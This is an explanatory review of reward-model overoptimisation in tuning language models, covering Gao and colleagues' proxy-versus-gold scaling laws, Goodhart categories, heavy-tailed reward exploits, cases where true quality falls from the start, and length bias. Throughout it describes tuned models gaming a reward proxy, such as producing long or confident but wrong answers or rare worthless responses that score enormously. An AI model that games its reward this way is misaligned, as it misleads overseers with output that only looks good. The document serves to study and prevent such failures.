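A smaller experiment tests low KL more directly. Crowdworkers rated the helpfulness of a 52-billion-parameter model under best-of-n selection with n at 1, 4, 16 and 64, and higher values clearly did better. By the formula, n = 4, 16 and 64 correspond to 0.6, 1.8 and 3.2 nats. (The researchers put the last at 4.2 nats because they used log n without the correction.) So there was no early turning point for these raters, but they came from the same workforce that often approved of broken links.

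Some of the improvement from full tuning was certainly real. Without worked examples in the prompt, the larger tuned models scored higher than their untuned counterparts on six of seven standard tests with known answers, all except the factual recall test TriviaQA, while small models got worse on average. With worked examples, the larger models did about as well as before tuning. This suggests that tuning mainly helped them recognise what was being asked, which made them more useful even if they knew no more than before.

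## A large reward model standing in for human judgement

To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model's scores, the "gold reward", in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and optimised language models against the imitations. This let them measure gold reward at many values of KL and fit formulas to the results. Gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, then fell. The early rise is good evidence that light tuning can raise gold reward despite the errors a small reward model makes when copying a larger one. The experiment can't show how the larger model's own errors affect tuning, because it counts that model's scores as correct.

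### How the experiment worked

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a project that tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues generated pairs of responses to such instructions and labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 labelled pairs, kept a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two even smaller proxies, which predicted the labels little better than chance.

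These labels were unusually clean because they always favoured the response with the higher gold score, however small the difference, whereas human labellers often disagree about close pairs. The researchers had tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, but found the results noisier. In this respect, the proxies had an easier task than a reward model trained on human labels.

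The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. For best-of-n, they drew up to 60,000 responses per prompt and reused them to estimate the result for every smaller n. The estimates at small n are precise because a large set of responses contains many pairs. But the weakest selection best-of-n can apply is choosing the better of two responses, so its curve has no measurements between 0 and 0.19 nats of KL divergence.

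Gao and colleagues also tried a language model with 6 billion parameters. It started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the proxy–gold gap was almost the same size, so the larger model did not seem to exploit the proxy more. They warn that this may change with models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

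### The two laws

Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference model. The constants α and β come from fitting the measurements, and they differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how steeply gold reward rises and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves bent less. Gold reward grows with √KL and then declines. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result the same way, then extends the experiment to a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

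The researchers found the formulas by trial and error. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The turning point for best-of-n takes one line of calculus. The slope of R with respect to d is α − 2βd, which stays positive until

d* = α / 2β

Gold reward peaks there, at α²/4β. Replacing β with α/2d* in the formula gives

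R = αd × (1 − d / 2d*)

Here αd is the straight line that gold reward would follow if it kept its initial slope, and the bracket is the fraction of that line's value that gold reward reaches. When d is a tenth of d*, the bracket equals 0.95, so gold reward is 5% below the line. Because KL is the square of d, this point is at 1% of the KL at which gold reward peaks. At the peak, gold reward is 50% below the line.

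The same steps for reinforcement learning give d* = e^(α/β − 1) and

R = βd × (1 + log(d*/d))

The table shows what the two formulas imply at different distances from the reference model. These are calculations from the laws, not measurements.

| KL, as a share of KL at the turning point | Best-of-n: shortfall from the straight line | Best-of-n: gain as a share of the peak gain | Reinforcement learning: gain as a share of the peak gain |
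|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 19% | 33% |
| 4% | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 85% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 400% | 100% | 0% | 61% |

By these formulas, with best-of-n, gold reward falls back to its starting value at four times the KL at which it peaks. With reinforcement learning, it does so at about 7.4 times.

The 5% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is calculated against a straight line with gold reward's own starting slope, not against the proxy score. It therefore doesn't measure the gap between proxy and gold reward.

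Suppose, as an invented example, that the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of d, while gold reward starts with a slope of 0.8 and peaks at 9 nats (d* = 3). At 0.09 nats the proxy has gained 0.30 and gold 0.23. About 0.01 of that 0.07 gap comes from the bend in the gold curve, and the rest comes from the different starting slopes. At 9 nats the proxy has gained 3.0 and gold 1.2, and the bend accounts for two-thirds of the gap. So a run can be far short of the gold peak and still gain noticeably less gold reward than proxy reward.

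### Where the formulas stop working

The reinforcement learning law can't be right at very low KL. Its slope is β log(d*/d), which grows without limit as d approaches zero. But by the small-change argument that Bai and colleagues gave, no score can start with a slope steeper than √2 times its standard deviation across the reference model's responses. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of 1, so its slope should start at no more than about 1.4.

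They acknowledge that the law probably fails near zero. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite starting slope, but it predicted high-KL results much worse. They also tried a power of d in place of the logarithm. This added another constant to fit, and the best fits used such small powers that the formula behaved almost like the logarithm. They kept the logarithm because it fitted and extrapolated better, which is a sensible reason when predicting the fall but not when studying the first nat of KL divergence.

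The law also looks unreliable around 1 nat. Gao and colleagues found that they could use one value of α for every proxy size in reinforcement learning. Since log d is zero at 1 nat, the law then gives the same gold reward for a 3-million-parameter proxy as for a 3-billion-parameter one. Below 1 nat, log d is negative, so the β term raises gold reward instead of lowering it. Smaller proxies have a larger β, so the law predicts that they outperform larger ones in this range. That is hard to believe, and the researchers don't suggest it.

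The problem also affects their estimate of what happens when developers retrain the reward model partway through tuning. If they divide a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the law gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term grows without limit as rounds are added, because each round restarts on the impossibly steep part of the curve. Gao and colleagues say the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. They expect the law to break down below some minimum distance, which they leave to further research.

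The proxy scores are also hard to fit at low KL. They eventually rise roughly in a straight line against d, but they bend early on, and a straight line fits the best-of-n scores poorly. Gao and colleagues never found a formula for the proxy scores that satisfied them. Their successful formulas describe only the gold reward, so Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the experiment as showing that the gap between proxy and true reward grows in a predictable form. Anyone interested in the early gap has to look at the measured points.

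Lambert describes the gold curve for reinforcement learning as having the same shape as that of best-of-n at about ten times the KL, with a much sharper fall for small reward models. The two methods look more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, which leaves out KL. Even then, reinforcement learning begins with a larger proxy–gold gap, meaning that early in the run it needs a bigger rise in proxy score to produce the same gold reward. Later it reaches a higher peak than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues don't explain the poor start, but it matters here because reinforcement learning changes the model itself, as developers usually do, and it does worse at the stage that people tend to regard as safe.

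Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. The penalty affected gold reward in much the same way as stopping the run early. This surprised a commenter on Gao and colleagues' forum post about the paper, since it means that the two procedures produce different models with the same gold reward. One of the researchers guessed that runs with a penalty need many more steps to reach the same KL and that "those extra steps do something weird". The researchers were less confident in their finding about the penalty than in their others, because it seemed sensitive to the settings of the training algorithm. If it holds, two lightly tuned models at the same KL may have exploited the proxy to different degrees.

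### A gap without a fall

Gao and colleagues explain the early gap with regressional Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. It applies when the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, so that a response with a very high score has probably been lucky as well as good. If both the gold reward and the noise follow normal distributions,

expected gold reward = average gold reward + [Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))] × (proxy score − average proxy score)

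where Var is the variance. With a gold variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the fraction in brackets is 0.8. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then 1.6 points above average on gold, and the other 0.4 is luck.

The fraction is the same for a response 0.1 points above average as for one 10 points above, so selection loses a fifth of its apparent gain from the first step. The fraction is also always positive, so noise of this kind can't make gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, so they conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or there is another kind of error.

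The researchers suggest measuring regressional Goodhart by the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α, the slope of the linear part of the gold reward. However, they rescaled the proxies before comparing them, which complicates this measurement. The clean labels showed which response had the higher gold score but not by how much, so the proxies' confidence was poorly calibrated. After the experiments, the researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by the factor that best matched its predicted choices to the gold model's probabilities on held-out pairs.

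In the example above, the best factor for small score differences is exactly 0.8, and multiplying the proxy scores by it removes the gap. The real reward models are messier, but the same rescaling has probably hidden some of the regressional effect in the published plots. The proxy and gold curves start close together partly because the researchers chose units that bring them together. The choice was reasonable, since the scores would otherwise hardly be comparable, but it makes the size of the early gap a poor measure of how harmless light tuning is.

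Rescaling can't change the gold curve, its turning point or the amount of selection lost to noise. In the example, picking responses by proxy score achieves about 89% of the gold gain from picking by gold score with the same number of draws. This fraction equals the correlation between the two scores, which is the square root of 0.8. Such a comparison would measure the early loss better than the distance between two rescaled lines.

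Gao and colleagues blame the later fall mainly on extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may reward length without limit, and optimisation will then keep lengthening answers after the extra length has stopped improving them. In other experiments with InstructGPT, the researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

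This explanation fits a decline that begins only at higher KL. The proxies learned from pairs of responses written by the reference model, so at low KL they were scoring text similar to their training data. Larger proxies were also more robust, which would explain why their β was smaller. But Gao and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly, and the version they published in 2023 omits the passage on extremal Goodhart while keeping the one on regressional Goodhart. A commenter on the forum post also doubted that the effects could be separated neatly into α and β. The person who replied defended the separation for the simple noise model but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

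Causal Goodhart, another of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, is closer to what pessimists worry about. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward model learns to reward length. Selecting for its score may then produce longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their experiment, with a gap between proxy and gold reward from the start that doesn't itself make gold reward fall. Cosmetic gains can therefore begin immediately, and someone who waits for gold reward to drop won't notice them.

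Retraining the reward model may not help much with regressional errors. In the formula for k rounds, fresh labels reduce the damage from the β term but leave α unchanged. Under the paper's assumptions, new data therefore delays the fall without reducing these errors.

### What the gold model counts as correct

The experiment's main limitation is that it leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want. In their forum post, Gao and colleagues say that this mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system the right objective. A reply in the discussion divides the possible errors in tuning from human feedback into three kinds: the reward model may be given unfamiliar responses, it may fit its labels imperfectly, and the labels may favour responses that only look good to the person judging them. The experiment tests the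 effects of the first two but can't test the third, because the gold score is its only measure of quality.

The clean labels make this worse. If the gold model gives higher scores to a confident tone, the more confident of two otherwise equal answers is always labelled as better, so the proxies have a perfectly consistent pattern to learn. A more accurate proxy would learn this pattern more faithfully, which would bring the two curves closer together without making the answers better.

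Shared error is a more serious problem here than in Anthropic's split-data test, where the two reward models learned from different choices by the same crowdworkers. In this experiment the gold model labelled the proxy's training data, so the proxy can learn any consistent bias in the gold model, and outputs that reflect that bias then earn gold reward. The gold model itself learned from human comparisons, and presumably picked up some of the labellers' tastes as well as some errors of its own.

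The gold and proxy models also used the same GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real tuning. The 2023 version of their paper adds that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate is likely to worsen as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Their largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. The larger proxies also had the gentlest curves, so the most reassuring results need the largest correction for this underestimate.

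The curves show that optimising against even a proxy far smaller than the gold model could raise gold reward before lowering it. This is evidence against the view that optimising any imperfect reward model immediately makes responses worse. The exceptions were proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, which learned almost nothing and so produced little gain.

The curves don't refute John Wentworth's claim that tuning on human approval hides problems from the people who give the approval. He is concerned with errors in the labels, and here the large reward model's labels are correct by definition. One could try to extend the result by analogy, since human approval is an imperfect proxy for what people would think after careful reflection, much as the small reward model is an imperfect proxy for the large one. Light optimisation for approval might then also improve quality as people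 would judge it on reflection, before further optimisation reduces it.

The analogy is reasonable where approval and quality are positively correlated in the reference model's responses, as they probably are for most everyday requests. But on questions where raters usually prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of ignorance, the correlation is negative, and quality falls from the first step even if the average over all questions rises.

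### Selection and reinforcement learning

The experiment came up in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous than selecting good responses. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) seemed no worse than prompting or filtering as a way to make a model helpful. A commenter, davidad, replied that human feedback is systematically wrong, since people approve of impressive confabulations much more than of "I don't know". He argued that ordinary text that looks well reasoned tends to be well reasoned, and that a pretrained model preserves some of this correlation. Filtering the model's responses keeps the correlation, but reinforcement learning pushes the model to break it.

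Another commenter, Erik Jenner, illustrated this with two positively correlated quantities, X and Y, which in davidad's terms would be looking good and being good. If one draws a thousand pairs and picks the one with the highest X, its Y will probably be high too. But if one changes the process that generates the pairs so that X is higher on average and leaves everything else alone, Y doesn't improve. Changing a model's parameters could raise X alone in this way, though Jenner was unsure what kinds of change reinforcement learning makes.

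Buck answered that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should, in theory, only reweight the responses the original model might have given, making each more likely the more the overseer likes it. If so, there is no general reason to expect it to break correlations more than best-of-n does. This theory assumes that the network can represent the reweighted distribution. Sam Marks, who worked out a toy model in which reinforcement learning does worse, noted that his model could not do this. He was also sceptical that it explained the overoptimisation seen in practice, because best-of-n overoptimises too.

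Buck also pointed to Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward depends on proxy reward in a similar way under both methods, though he doubted that either side would treat it as much evidence about the long term. It is mixed evidence even about the short term. Reinforcement learning has a larger initial gap between proxy and gold reward, which fits davidad's argument, but its gold reward later reaches a higher peak, which counts against it.

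davidad's next objection was more important. He distinguished between the learned reward, a human's click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the verdict of a whole research group with unlimited time to consider a single answer. He took the experiment's proxy and gold rewards to correspond to the learned reward and the click, but said his worry was the difference between the click and the considered verdict. If anything, this overstates how close the experiment comes to human judgement, since its gold reward is only a network's prediction of a human click.

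### A reproduction with open models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the general pattern with publicly available models. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the language model had 1.4 billion. With PPO, gold reward rose and then fell, and more training data for the proxy led to better results. The original curves are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI's models.

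The fall under best-of-n was harder to reproduce. Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, and found overoptimisation difficult to see with clean labels. It became visible when they swapped the labels on 25% of the pairs, which is roughly how often human labellers disagree. With good labels, then, best-of-n may cause no measurable fall even with far more draws than a developer would normally use. But the labels were clean only because the set-up was synthetic, and the turning point evidently depends on label quality.

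Random label noise is also a mild test of the mistakes human raters might make, because the swapped labels were scattered errors, and the gold model that still judged the results did not share them.

Coste and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent overoptimisation. They trained five proxies and optimised either the lowest of the five scores or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. By the gold model's scores, both methods eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-n, and also under PPO when combined with a small KL penalty.

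The sample answers suggest what those scores may not have captured. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a model tuned by PPO against a single proxy gave a visibly bad answer, repeating that the airport was a major hub for airlines until it had filled a long paragraph. Coste and colleagues describe the answers from their two more cautious methods as strong. All four name Seattle–Tacoma International Airport, but they put it 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, so at least three of the distances are wrong. The answers come from the end of optimisation, not from low KL, and Coste and colleagues don't report their individual gold scores. Still, a precise distance makes an answer look well informed, and a reward model trained to favour such details can't necessarily distinguish true ones from false ones.

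## When the turning point can come early

Keeping KL small limits how much the average gold reward can change, as long as extreme gold scores are rare. The direction of the change depends instead on whether the responses the proxy favours are better or worse than the reference model's other responses. In Gao and colleagues' experiment they were mostly better, so gold reward rose before it fell. With some other proxies, gold reward has fallen from the start. In theory, a model can gain a lot of proxy reward at almost zero KL without improving at all.

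### How much a KL budget can buy

Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on gold reward that depends on both the KL budget and the amount of preference data. They imagine a large pool of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. Each response has probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. Labellers compare M pairs of responses, and a policy uses the results to choose a suitable one. Its average gain over a reference policy that ignores gold reward obeys

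gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses and K is the KL budget in nats. The min means the gain is limited by whichever is scarcer, optimisation or data.

The proof of the K part is short. It starts from a standard inequality, which holds for any number f that one can attach to a response:

average of f under the tuned model ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the reference model)

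Let f be t × (gold reward − its average under the reference model), where t is any positive number. The left side is then t times the gain. Gold reward is normally distributed under the reference model, which makes the logarithm on the right equal to t²σ²/2. Dividing both sides by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, and the right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so the tightest limit is their sum, σ√(2K).

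Aouad and colleagues use this argument only for gains, but it also applies to losses. Replacing f with −f shows that average gold reward can't fall by more than σ√(2K) either. At 0.01 nats, the average can move by at most 0.14 standard deviations in either direction, and at 1 nat by at most 1.4. So when gold reward is normally distributed, a small KL rules out a large early fall in the average, but not a small one.

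The data part of the limit comes from the number of responses that labellers compared. In this model, comparisons give no information about any other responses. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy can't do better than choose the best of those, and the expected maximum of N normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N).

Suppose p is 0.01, an invented figure. With 600 comparisons, the data term is log 13, or 2.6 nats, and KL beyond that can't raise the highest possible gain. With 300,000 comparisons, the data term is 8.7 nats, so 500 times as much data raises the highest possible gain only from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in line with log(pM), because a larger budget risks overoptimisation.

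However, the theorem gives a ceiling and doesn't predict a decline. In the example showing that gains of this order are achievable, the proxy score of each response is its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. Expected gold and proxy reward are then equal for any policy, so a larger budget can't make expected gold reward fall. A fall requires a proxy that misestimates expected gold reward from its data, for example by giving confident scores to responses unlike any in its training data.

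Scarce data does not force an early fall in true reward either. Aouad and colleagues prove that a good proxy can deliver gains proportional to √K for K all the way down to zero, as long as the comparisons cover a few suitable responses. For very small budgets, their policy takes two suitable responses and picks the better one with probability (1 + √K)/2, slightly more than half. With error-free labels, this gains about 0.56σ√K, or 40% of the ceiling. With noisy labels, the gain is smaller but still positive.

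The experiments testing the theory used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Best-of-n sampling went up to 8,192 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts.

The highest gold reward that each proxy reached grew roughly with √(log M), as predicted. This formula fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies, but barely better for the smallest, and slightly worse for the smallest when the labels were noisy. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted sampled responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, though they didn't tune a model this way. Because these fits describe the height of the gold peak and not the KL at which it occurs, they support the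 diminishing value of data more directly than the recommended budget.

Like Gao and colleagues' experiment, neither the theory nor this test of it can detect biases in the gold reward itself.

### An enormous score for a rare response

The same kind of limit applies to proxy reward as to gold reward only if extreme proxy scores are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true value plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with wealth or financial returns. The paper shows that if the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed while true value is not, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL whose true value is no better than the reference model's.

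Suppose the reward model gives huge scores to certain worthless responses, with higher scores for rarer ones, and all other responses score zero on average. The tuned model behaves exactly like the reference model, except that it occasionally gives one of these worthless responses. If that response has probability q under the reference model and α under the tuned model, the KL divergence is roughly α log(α/q).

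| Score of the worthless response | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the tuned model | Gain in average proxy reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.0013 |

The tuned model gains the same 10 points in each row, at about an eighth of the KL in the row above. KL falls this much because the model uses the response a tenth as often with each row, while the logarithm in the KL formula grows only slightly. In the last row, 9,999 responses in 10,000 are as good as before, so gold reward hardly changes.

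This result depends on the heavy tail. If the score grew only with the logarithm of rarity, the response in the last row would score 23, and giving it once in 10,000 times would add only 0.002 points to the average score. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a quantity is light-tailed, its average can't rise much at a small KL.

This isn't strictly an early turning point, because gold reward stays flat. It would fall noticeably only if the rare response were extremely harmful, not merely worthless. A reply to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), a forum post that presents the same argument, explains that KL puts basically no limit on the average of anything heavy-tailed. If true value were heavy-tailed too, its average could end up anywhere.

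The proof also shows only that such policies exist, not that tuning would find them. A commenter on the post objected that the model would have to produce these responses during training, where their scores would be easy to spot as outliers. The numbers in the table strengthen the objection. The last row's response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing even once in a million samples from the reference model, and reinforcement learning can't directly reward a response the model never gives. The reply accepted the criticism as fair, but raised the concern that future training methods might optimise better and make outliers harder to observe.

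Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to rise together in ordinary training with a KL penalty. They worry more about runs that hold KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the proxy reward is large, they argue, a model can raise it further without increasing KL by trading ordinary quality for more extreme exploits.

The forum post suggests either limiting scores to a fixed range or capping the factor by which tuning can raise any response's probability. With a cap of ten, the probability of the response in the last row could rise only from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion. Best-of-n already has such a cap, because it can't make any response more than n times as probable. For the last row's response to appear once in 10,000 times, best-of-n would need about a million draws per prompt, which is a KL of 12.8 nats instead of 0.0013.

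### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the Pythia-based model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify, but a tuned chat model would rarely produce such strings.

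Random sampling is a poor way to find extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses, but it was extremely improbable under the chat model. Using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02, far less than selecting good responses could at the same KL.

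This is fairly good evidence that these two reward models don't have the problem at low KL. It isn't conclusive, because nobody can search all possible sequences, and a better search might find higher scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that common open reward models appear approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

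Zhang and colleagues therefore artificially made a reward heavy-tailed. They trained a small proxy on Anthropic's preference data, raised its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, and tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model against these scores. A stronger reward model provided the gold scores. With a KL penalty, gold reward first rose and then collapsed. So even with these exaggerated scores, tuning didn't lead directly to the worst policies that theory allows. A different penalty, which more strongly discourages making any response many times more probable, largely prevented the collapse.

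Stretching the scores this way doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would have chosen the same responses as before. The stretching becomes a problem when tuning also depends on the size of the scores.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" to describe bounded scores with many responses close to the maximum, and recommends more cautious selection on prompts with this pattern. This sense of the term is very different from another, in which a rare response gets an enormous score.

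Light-tailed error alone doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality aren't independent, because the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. If so, the timing of the fall depends on which responses the reward model gets wrong.

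### When gold reward falls from the start

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this for best-of-n, where only the proxy's ranking matters. Let r(u) be the average gold reward of responses at proxy rank u, where 0 is the reference model's worst response and 1 its best. Weighting r(u) by the best-of-n density gives the winner's average gold reward:

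R(n) = ∫ r(u) × n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes four possible patterns as n grows. Gold reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. It can keep rising even if the proxy scores every response incorrectly. The paper gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward, which leaves the ranking perfect.

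R can have more than one turning point even when gold reward is bounded, contrary to a theorem presented by Khalaf and colleagues. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses ranked below 0.5 and for those between 0.90 and 0.99, and 0 for the rest. The average gold reward is 0.59 for a single draw, falls to 0.37 at n = 3, rises to 0.71 at n = 25, and falls to 0.05 by n = 300. The proof fails because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n.

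A weaker version, that R can't have more turning points than r, does hold. If quality improves with proxy rank for most responses and then declines near the top, best-of-n can produce only one peak. This pattern is plausible for many reward models, so the theorem's conclusion may often be right in practice.

Their test for telling the four patterns apart also needs care. It uses the slope of r at its two ends, which shows whether quality rises or falls with rank among the responses the proxy ranks lowest and highest. If quality rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the test predicts a rise followed by a fall.

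But suppose r climbs from 0 to 1 over the bottom tenth of ranks and then declines steadily to 0 at the top. The slopes fit the prediction, but gold reward drops from 0.50 for a single draw to 0.37 for the better of two. The predicted peak is at a value of n below 1, the smallest number of responses that can be drawn.

For the smallest real step, there is a simpler test. With n = 2, the density is 2u, and the average of u is one half, so

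R(2) − R(1) = 2 × covariance of gold reward and proxy rank

Picking whichever of two responses the proxy scores higher, which gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, therefore lowers gold reward exactly when gold reward and proxy rank are negatively correlated across the reference model's responses. The small-change argument that Bai and colleagues used shows that very light reinforcement learning follows almost the same rule, with the proxy's score in place of its rank.

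This helps explain why gold reward usually starts to fall late. A proxy that is wrong only about the responses it scores highest can still correlate positively with gold reward overall, and light selection seldom reaches those responses. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and a proxy that was accurate except among the top 5% to 20%, where they reversed its ranking. Gold reward rose and then fell.

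*Chasing the Tail* (2025) also reports that performance can look acceptable at small KL and then collapse if the proxy is inaccurate among high-reward responses. Conversely, a proxy that ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate KL. But errors about ordinary responses matter most at the beginning, when the tuned model still gives mostly ordinary responses, so such a proxy could lower gold reward at first and raise it later.

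A theoretical result also favours light optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information a proxy is allowed to contain about true reward, some proxy improves on existing performance if optimisation is weak enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". It doesn't guarantee that a particular reward model is such a proxy.

### Early falls in practice

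Khalaf and colleagues also looked for these patterns with trained reward models, using Coste and colleagues' data. They took gold scores from a public reward model and trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n to 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses per prompt.

Some proxies disagreed with the gold model so consistently that gold reward fell as soon as selection began. In those cases, a random response from the reference model was the best choice. In some runs with noisy labels, gold reward fell or stayed flat at first and improved only with many more draws. Overoptimisation was generally more pronounced when the proxy had less data or noisier labels.

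These results show that an early fall can happen with a learned reward model, not only in theory. However, the proxies were tiny, and Khalaf and colleagues don't estimate how often an immediate fall occurs. They speculate that errors may appear sooner in a proxy trained on plenty of data, while a proxy trained on little data may produce a misleading early gain. This seems to conflict with the general finding that more data helps.

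*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a sharper fall. They used reinforcement learning to tune an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward came from a hand-made score that counted citations, legal jargon and words, rather than from a reward model. The table shows three early checkpoints, with accuracy measured on 84 held-out questions.

| Training step | KL in the training log | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
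|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.002 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 33% |

Training software often logs KL per token, so the KL figures may understate the divergence over a whole answer. If they are per token, a 200-token answer would have moved about 1.5 nats by step 45, which is still light tuning by the standards of reinforcement learning.

The fall fits the correlation rule. Before training, Sahoo and Shenk scored answers on how lawyerly they looked, using a measure that depended almost entirely on length. Answers with higher scores were already slightly less likely to be correct, so rewarding length favoured incorrect answers from the first step.

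Much of the lost accuracy may have come from formatting, though. The model had to put its verdict on the last line, and the researchers cut off every answer at 256 tokens. As answers grew longer, many probably ended before the verdict. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet separate this from a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer. They also ran the experiment only once. In addition, a reward model trained on human preferences would normally have learned something about correctness.

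Before tuning anything, developers can check for an immediate fall by drawing pairs of responses from the reference model, asking people which is better, and seeing whether the reward model agrees with them more often than chance. A reward model that fails this test is a poor choice even for light tuning. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the test can't reveal errors that the reward model shares with the people judging the pairs.

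## Length and style: how much of an early gain is surface

To look for a bias that people share with a reward model, researchers can hold one surface feature fixed and measure how much of the gain remains. They have done this most often with length, which is easy to count. In one experiment, length accounted for 85% of the gain in proxy reward even under a strong KL penalty, while in another it accounted for less than half. Several newer reward models depend less on length, but they still favour confident wrong answers over hesitant ones.

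### Tuning without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that tune a language model directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on the fact that the usual objective, average reward minus β × KL, has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

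where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

Any tuned model therefore has an "implicit reward", which we can calculate from its probabilities. Z is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. DPO puts the implicit reward into that formula and adjusts the language model to maximise the probability it gives to people's choices.

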